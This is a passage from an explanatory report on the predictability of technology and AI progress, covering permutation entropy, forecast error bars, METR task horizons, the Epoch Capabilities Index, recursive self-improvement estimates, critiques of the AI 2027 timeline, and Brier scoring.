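Garland, James and Bradley (2014), in *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, checked whether such scores match the accuracy of real forecasts. They ran three programs 15 times each and recorded how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. One program passed through six phases, which they treated separately, and this gave them 120 series in total. They scored each series with a version of the measure that gives large swings more weight, and forecast it in four ways.

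For a simple looping program, the scaled entropy was 0.51, and the best method's error was about a twentieth of the no-change forecast's. For a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, the entropy was 0.94, and none of the more elaborate methods beat the no-change forecast. One phase of the third program was an exception, with an entropy of 0.96 but fairly good scores. Garland and colleagues traced this to brief dips in the series, which made the no-change forecast unusually poor and the other methods look better by comparison. The 120 series also come from only eight processes, so the overall correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if the series were independent.

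The measure is useful for spotting a bad method. On the looping program, a standard linear method had an error twelve times as large as a nonlinear one. The low entropy showed that the series had plenty of structure to exploit, so the large error came from the method. An earlier study of such traces, *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance* (2013), found that series with an entropy below about 0.7 were highly predictable, while above about 0.97 the complexity of a series could hide any regularity. These studies concern how a computer behaves while running a program, so they are not evidence about how fast computers improve.

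*On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (Scarpino and Petri, 2019) applied the measure to more than 25 years of weekly US case counts for nine diseases, including measles, influenza and polio. Most individual outbreaks were predictable, but for every disease the score fell as the series grew longer. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, reports a significant drop beyond 10 to 16 weeks.

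Part of this decline could arise because a short series contains few windows, so it can't show many different orders and tends to score well even if it is random. In the worked example, four triples can have an entropy of at most 2, so predictability is at least 0.23 whatever the numbers are. Scarpino and Petri required each series to be longer than *d*! and checked that adding data barely changed the estimate. They also simulated models with fixed rules and found that the scores stayed steady. They concluded that the way the diseases spread was probably changing over time. The entropy of measles cases in Texas rose shortly after vaccination began, which fits that explanation.

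They also rescaled time for each disease by its basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Much of the difference between diseases then followed a common relationship, as we would expect if the diseases differ mainly in degree. But the reproduction number doesn't include how long one infection takes to cause the next, so it isn't a unit of time, and the reason for the match is unclear.

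Scarpino and Petri report that Frank Pennekamp and colleagues (2019) found a strong correlation between permutation entropy and forecast accuracy in ecology. *On the forecastability of food insecurity* applies the same measure to hunger data and also cites ecological evidence that forecast errors rise with entropy.

### Why permutation entropy fails on most technology data

Farmer and Lafond note that their cost series often have only 15 or 20 yearly values. A 15-year series has 13 overlapping triples, or about two for each of the six possible orders. Garland and colleagues suggest that an average of 100 per order might be enough for reliable statistics. For triples, that would take about 600 years of annual data.

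Some products have weekly prices, which would supply 600 values in less than 12 years. But another problem is that a series that only rises or only falls has an entropy of zero, according to *Predictability of human mobility during the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States*. A price that falls every year therefore scores as perfectly predictable, whether it falls by 10% each time or by 2% in some years and 60% in others.

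This can rank technologies in the wrong order. If yearly shocks follow a normal distribution, Farmer and Lafond's figures imply that the cost of transistors rises in only about 2% of years, compared with about 25% for solar modules. Almost every triple for transistors will therefore be "highest, middle, lowest". Transistors will look far more predictable than solar modules, even though their future cost is less certain.

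Removing the trend doesn't solve this. If costs follow a random walk with drift and independent shocks, the yearly changes are noise around a constant average. With enough data, an analyst would measure their predictability as near zero, even though a forecaster who knows the average change can say a good deal about costs ten years ahead. Permutation entropy suits long series that go up and down, such as case counts, much better than cost trends.

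### Carrying error bars from one field to another

In the fourth test, a forecaster starts with a formula whose 95% ranges contain 95% of outcomes in one field. She estimates the volatility and the unit of time in another field, applies the formula there, and measures its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. If coverage is wrong by a similar amount at every horizon, the ranges may only need a different width. If coverage worsens as the horizon grows, the formula has the wrong shape.

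Suppose a cost follows a random walk with a known drift, and someone forecasts it with weather-like error bars that widen for five years and then stop. If the error bars cover 95% of outcomes at five years, they will cover only about 67% at 20. Error bars that keep widening would become too wide for daily temperatures, with coverage approaching 100%.

Farmer and Lafond's comparison of 53 technologies came close to this test, but they fitted their correction for correlated shocks to the same errors they were checking. A stricter test would be to set the correction using chemicals, say, and check the coverage for energy technologies. The next step would be to try physical series with a trend and a similar number of yearly values, such as the lengths of retreating glaciers.

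The error bars should come from hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which error bars based on how well a model fitted past data were too narrow. The number of series limits what the test can detect. With 53 independent series and a true coverage of 95%, measured coverage would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, so the test could detect a fall to 67% but not a fall to 92%.

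### Social outcomes as a third group

If technology differs from physical systems because people invent, finance and buy it, forecasts of technology should resemble forecasts of other human affairs more than forecasts of the weather. Social outcomes are therefore a useful third group in all four tests.

The largest experiment of this sort is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues asked researchers to predict six outcomes for American children and their households when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each. Participants also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest. This made the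 task easier than a true forecast, in which nobody's outcome would be known.

Salganik and colleagues scored 160 teams by the fraction of squared error they eliminated relative to a baseline that predicted the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the baseline's. A simple model with four variables, three of them about the mother at the child's birth, did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' errors depended much more on which family they were predicting than on which method they used.

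Scores for different outcomes are also hard to compare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* makes this point about the challenge, where 6% of families in the training data experienced eviction and 21% a layoff. The same problem would arise in comparing scores for forecasts of rare inventions with scores for forecasts of common rainstorms.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the grades were so hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They divide the expected squared error into irreducible error, which is the variation among children who look identical in the data, and learning error, which comes from the model's mistake about the average for such children. If these children's grades have a variance of 0.40 and the model is wrong about their average by 0.2,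 the expected squared error is 0.40 + 0.2² = 0.44, of which a better model could remove only 0.04.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after the data ended. One girl's father died and her mother became depressed. One boy spent a term of online classes playing video games in the basement, and his grade average was 1.75, not the 3.15 the model had predicted. Other causes existed earlier, but the surveys had left them out or measured them too coarsely. "Irreducible" here means irreducible with those data, and the interviews can't show how much of the error a better survey would remove.

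These results show that individual lives are hard to predict from surveys, but they are weak evidence about how predictable social totals are. A solar price reflects the work of thousands of people, so the fair comparison would be something like a country's average grades or its yearly number of evictions.

### How the choice of task changes the answer

Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, showed how much such choices matter. They took one month of Twitter posts and one model that used an author's past success to predict how widely a post would spread. Across all the posts, the model left 60% of the variation in spread unexplained. When they used only some of the posts and measured how well the model separated successful ones from the rest, the results could have been described as "extremely accurate". They considered both designs defensible.

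The same is true of a solar forecast. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, there is about a 91% chance that solar modules will be cheaper in ten years, but only about an 11% chance that their price will then be within 10% of the median forecast. Someone could use the first figure to argue that technology is highly predictable, or the second to argue the opposite.

Hofman and colleagues also warn about "peeking", in which a forecaster watches a post begin to spread before predicting how far it will go. *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013) reports an accuracy of over 90% for such forecasts. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin and Hofman used only information from before each post and explained less than half of the variation in spread. Forecasts of adoption from the first 5% of an S-curve also involve peeking, since the technology has already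 started to succeed. They should be compared with forecasts of a storm that has already formed rather than forecasts of where one will form.

High accuracy can also mean little when most cases have the same outcome. If 95% of posts never spread, always predicting that a post won't spread is 95% accurate. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) avoids this problem by predicting whether a post that has reached a certain size will double in size. About half do, so guessing is right only about half the time. Technology forecasters could do the same by predicting whether a price will end above or below its current median forecast.

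Even with a fair task, a low score may reflect a poor method or a system that nobody could predict well. Hofman and colleagues therefore want researchers to estimate the best possible score as well as the best achieved so far. Martin and Hofman tried this by simulating how posts spread through an artificial network, and found that the realistic limit was not far above what their models had achieved. That estimate depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter. Meteorologists can base their simulations on more trustworthy equations than technology forecasters can, so estimates of the best possible score will be less certain for technology than for weather.

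### The evidence so far and the missing data

Of the four tests, only the shape of error growth shows a clear difference in kind. It separates daily weather from improving costs, but not physical systems as a group from technologies as a group. The disease results suggest that rescaling can bring different biological systems closer together, as it does for technology costs. The Fragile Families results come from individual people, so we can't yet use them to judge whether technology trends belong with social outcomes.

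The most valuable missing dataset would cover technologies that researchers chose while they were new and followed whether or not they succeeded. The cost and S-curve studies covered only technologies that had succeeded, so forecast errors for new technologies in general may grow differently from the errors those studies measured. The Fragile Families study avoided this problem by recruiting families at a child's birth, before anyone knew how the children would fare.

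A technology version would need yearly data on cost and performance, probability forecasts at several horizons, and a matching set of physical series scored by the same rules. About 80 independent technologies would be enough to distinguish 95% coverage from 90%, though shared shocks would raise that number. If researchers started today, they could first check ten-year forecasts in 2036. They could get results sooner by taking an old list of promising innovations, such as Kahn and Wiener's from 1967, and reconstructing what happened to the cost of each one, including those that failed.

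## How AI progress behaves as a forecasting problem

Some measures of AI progress follow much steadier trends than others. The steadiest trend is the improvement in how well models predict text as developers train them with more computing power. Most people would rather know what work AI systems will be able to do and when, but those abilities have been measured for less time and in less stable units.

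### From training loss to useful abilities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how poorly it predicts. If the model gives the correct word a probability of *q*, its loss on that word is −ln *q*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for 10%. Developers average the loss over text that the model hasn't seen.

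In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues reported that the loss follows a power law as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing power. A common form of the law is

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict every word. If *b* is 0.1, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss above *L*∞ by about 21%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much computing power. The formula is Wright's law with computing power in place of cumulative production.

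The constants depend on how people train the models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. A better balance gave a lower loss for the same computing power, so forecasts from the earlier curve would have been too pessimistic.

Forecasting a model's loss differs from forecasting what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful. Sudden jumps are especially hard to forecast because results from small models show no sign of them.

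Whether a trend appeared also depended on how researchers ran the tests. On a set of common-sense questions, one study found a clean trend and another found that performance went up and down. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% figure applies to one collection of tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that a model's loss corresponds to its abilities, even across changes in size and design, provided the training text stays the same.

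Commercial developers change their training methods. After the first stage of training, they also train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The loss from the first stage can't reflect what a model gains later, so forecasters also need direct measures of ability.

### Extrapolating the task horizon

The most influential such measure is the task horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's chart of it has attracted so much attention from investors and researchers that The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it with Moore's law.

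As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert would take over each task in a set, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

where *P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *s* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the task horizon. A task horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert 12 hours, however long the model takes.

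Many jobs require a success rate higher than 50%. METR originally estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates that the 50% horizon doubled every 196.5 days in data from 2019 onwards, every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards, and every 88.6 days from 2024 onwards. The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The table extends the trend from there.

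| Start of the data | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | 158 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | 574 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours | about 3,600 hours |

After two years, the slowest rate gives tasks that take a person about a month of full-time work, and the fastest gives tasks that take nearly two years. All three calculations use the same formula and starting value, so they differ only because of the choice of data. Leaving out older data makes the record more relevant, since the oldest models resemble today's very little, but it may leave only a handful of models at the frontier.

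The starting value is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of about 13. The fastest and slowest trends take about 20 months to move that far apart, and only after that does the choice of data matter more than uncertainty about the present horizon. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, too, uncertainty about the trend eventually outweighs everything else.

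Small corrections to the starting value matter less. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours and lowered this to about 12 in March 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That correction equals 24 days of progress at the fastest rate of growth and 54 days at the slowest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an early check on these trends in November 2026 by updating METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

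OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven months after Opus 4.6. Extrapolating the three trends from 12 hours gives about 25, 37 and 62 hours for that date. If a working week is 40 hours, the middle trend, at 37, came closest. But METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable.

### The Epoch index and the break of 2024

The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty, finding the values that best reproduce the known results. A system that scores 50% on a hard test can therefore rank above one that scores 90% on an easy test, even if the two never took the same test. Averaging over many tests smooths out much of the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues found in single tasks.

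Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Extending the old trend for two years from that date would have predicted a gain of about 16 points instead of about 30, a shortfall equal to almost a year of progress at the new rate. Epoch AI also reports that METR's task horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A new idea therefore seems to have changed the rate of progress.

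A sudden increase in the rate of AI progress has very different implications from a rate that keeps rising. To test which of these the data supported, Epoch AI in April 2026 fitted several curves, including straight lines and curves that keep getting steeper, to four measures of progress. It then checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed a clear acceleration, and those three were best described by two separate straight lines, one before the break and one after.

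The units of such an index are partly arbitrary, which weakens any claim about a gradual acceleration. Stretching the upper end of the scale would turn a steady trend into an accelerating one with no change in the models. A sharp break is more robust, because any smooth change of scale preserves both its date and the ratio between the slopes just before and after it. The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence about the exact shape of the curve on either side.

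### When the unit of measurement changes

Weather forecasters can compare today's temperature with one from 1950 because a degree hasn't changed. AI researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models usually soon score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation, and somebody then writes a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Nobody can forecast benchmark scores for 2035, because tests hard enough for that year's models don't exist yet.

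METR tried to escape this cycle by measuring tasks in human working time, since a minute of work means roughly the same thing on an easy test as on a hard one. But METR still needs tasks that are too hard for the best models, and it has to know how long people take to do them. In January 2026 its set contained 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

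A small number of long tasks makes long horizons very uncertain. Suppose a model attempts 31 independent tasks at exactly its horizon. Its measured success rate will have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 31) ≈ 9 percentage points

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. For a model with a curve like GPT-5's, whose 50% horizon was more than five times its 80% horizon, an error of 9 points in the success rate (one standard error) changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.6. Two standard errors change it by a factor of 2.4. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the data do little to limit how high the estimate can go, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the recent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

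Changing the tasks can also change the trend. METR's January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster comparing results from before and after the update could mistake the change in tasks for faster progress.

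Other critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer can score all of them, that none requires dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Witkin also considers METR's sample of human workers biased and too small. The trend will still give the right growth rate if real work is harder by a constant factor, but not if AI models are improving faster on neat tasks than on messy ones.

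METR's November update included some less tidy tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These tasks matter for forecasts of AI research, which involves deciding what is worth trying as well as writing code.

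A company's internal data provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, succeeded on the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By November, news reports were crediting GPT-6 Astra with a task horizon of about a week, but in October OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the tasks in both groups.

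Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real progress is much slower than METR's chart suggests, using an 80% success rate. A rough calculation shows how much the choice of success rate matters. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks and fit METR's type of curve through them, we get the following horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
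|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is far shorter than METR's, but it doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's figure. The 80% horizon barely grows. None of these numbers is reliable, because each curve has only two points and the 80% values are well below the length of any task in the data. Still, Naam's objection looks much stronger for the level of ability and for reliable performance than for the growth of the 50% horizon.

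OpenAI also warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures. If researchers give a better model harder work, its success rate will understate its progress. The report also gives OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, on which the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 on Epoch's version.

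### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI models now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, whereas solar panels don't help design better solar panels. If better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models, the rate of progress could keep rising. People call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

When AI speeds up AI research, the effect on progress depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in research output improves AI by 0.8%. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so a 1% improvement in AI leads to a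 further improvement of 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on. The total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7%. This feedback amplifies progress but can't sustain an acceleration by itself. If the product were above 1, each further improvement would be larger than the one before.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seemed to be getting stronger. They also said that AI systems might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

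*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers how much harder research may become as models advance, which would weaken the self-improvement loop. It includes the delay before a better model makes researchers more productive, while people train it, test it and learn to use it. If each round of improvement multiplies the speed of research by 1.2, four rounds will roughly double it. That takes one year if a round lasts three months, and four years if it lasts a year.

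The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

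This estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, in which the growth rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

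METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, that guess implies it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also had some internal disagreements.

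Employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A large gain in part of the work can produce a small gain overall. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The employees may also have been wrong. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and considered the results weak evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

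METR has tried to measure AI's contribution to research more directly with another new unit, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so few easy improvements remained. One contest is also a narrow sample of AI research.

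The companies are cautious about how far the process has gone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI says humans remain central to its research, and its staff say people came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, according to the Russian report.

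Anthropic has set a warning threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

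Even a confirmed doubling could be another single step, like the one in 2024, rather than part of a continuing rise. If Anthropic's rate stays at twice the old one, the next year will produce two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rate doubles again smoothly over that year, it will produce roughly 2.9 years' worth. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the past year suggests that these two cases would be hard to tell apart by the end of 2027.

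The answer would affect how forecast errors grow. Suppose the logarithm of the task horizon grows at a rate *g*, and *g* itself rises by *c* each year. After *τ* years, the total growth is

*gτ* + ½*cτ*²

An error in *g* adds to the forecast error in proportion to the horizon, as it does for costs, but an error in *c* adds to it in proportion to the square of the horizon. No rescaling can turn this error law into the one for solar modules or transistors. A lasting feedback loop would therefore make AI progress different in kind from the improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, at least until shortages of computing power or energy, or the difficulty of further research, slowed it.

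### How recent forecasts have fared

Many careful forecasts of AI abilities have been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% and the AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores.

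On a squared-error score, the superforecasters' penalty is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks. These misses probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than independent misses would be.

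People who work on the measurements have made similar errors. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher reviews a January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% task horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and the researcher already thought the forecast was much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the outcome lies near the 80th percentile or above it, which is an ordinary miss for a single forecast.

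The most disputed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group in Berkeley. Its dates came partly from a model of the task horizon. The model assigned a probability of about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model.

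Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The doublings then add up to

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. titotal objected that this makes the forecast strangely insensitive to how capable AI is today. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, from three starting points.

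| Horizon today | Ordinary exponential growth | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 76 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 102 months | 41 months |

A model that could manage only one-second tasks would need more than four extra years under exponential growth, but ten extra months under the superexponential version. A forecast that uses the superexponential curve therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings get faster, and titotal argued that neither the past data nor the scenario's arguments supported that assumption well enough.

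The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and changed their model, but they defended the basic idea. They argued that an AI that could do everything a person can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argued that going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. These arguments are a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but they don't show that it has begun or that each doubling should be 10% faster than the last.

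They also replied that people have to plan for AI somehow, and that an explicit model with known flaws lets others find the weak points. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly praised the critique as the kind of response that publishing a detailed model makes possible. The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025.

Early progress was slower than the scenario predicted. In August 2025, when GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, commenters on tdo's post noted that its superexponential line implied a horizon of about four hours by the end of the year. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was about 75%. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as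 fast as in the scenario.

Opinions changed after METR's report on Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reads the report's estimate of a doubled rate of progress as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He also concedes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one step. Naam, writing in the same month, judged the *AI 2027* scenario far too fast, based on the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed reliably at work.

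## Which forecasting methods carry over to AI

In the same month, Mowshowitz and Naam disagreed about whether AI was ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027* or far behind it. Meteorologists can settle such arguments quickly because they score everyone's forecasts by the same rules. Forecasters in other fields have methods to account for human choices, estimate the risk of rare disasters and combine many predictions into one. All these methods depend on conditions that AI forecasting only partly meets.

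### Scoring forecasts against a baseline

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to score forecasts that give probabilities. The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the scores of three invented forecasts.

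| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will any model score above 80% on a certain test by June? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will a certain company release a new model by March? | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will any model's task horizon pass 100 hours by December? | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The Brier score is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.137. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the forecaster's skill relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.137 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.45.

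Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

Scoring forecasts requires many clear questions with short deadlines. People who forecast AI can write such questions, and the forecasting website Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute have both run tournaments that include them. Forecasters also need a demanding baseline, which for AI means assuming the recent trend continues rather than assuming "no change". They can turn that trend into a probability by using an error range from hindcasts, which test the same method on past data.

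Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, warn that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them. Even with objective scores, a supplier can choose the variables and periods that make the forecasts look best. AI weather models also change so quickly that Bröcker and colleagues want a standard set of scores to track over time. Applying this to forecasts of AI progress would mean choosing the tests in advance and, whenever a test changes, running the old and new versions of it side by side.

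A good average score can hide an important failure. When Storm Ciarán hit Europe in November 2023, AI weather models generally predicted its track correctly but not the strength of its winds. Similarly, someone who accurately forecasts an index of AI ability may be wrong about the one task an employer cares about. Bröcker and colleagues therefore recommend also testing AI weather models on measures where they do badly, though they acknowledge such measures are hard to find systematically.

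### Keeping a record of old forecasts

Weather centres can correct a model's systematic errors using hindcasts, which are forecasts of past weather run from the data available at the time. People who forecast AI can't test their own judgment this way because they already know what happened, so they have to record their predictions and reasons when they make them.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced tentative plans to revise the group's forecasts every quarter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

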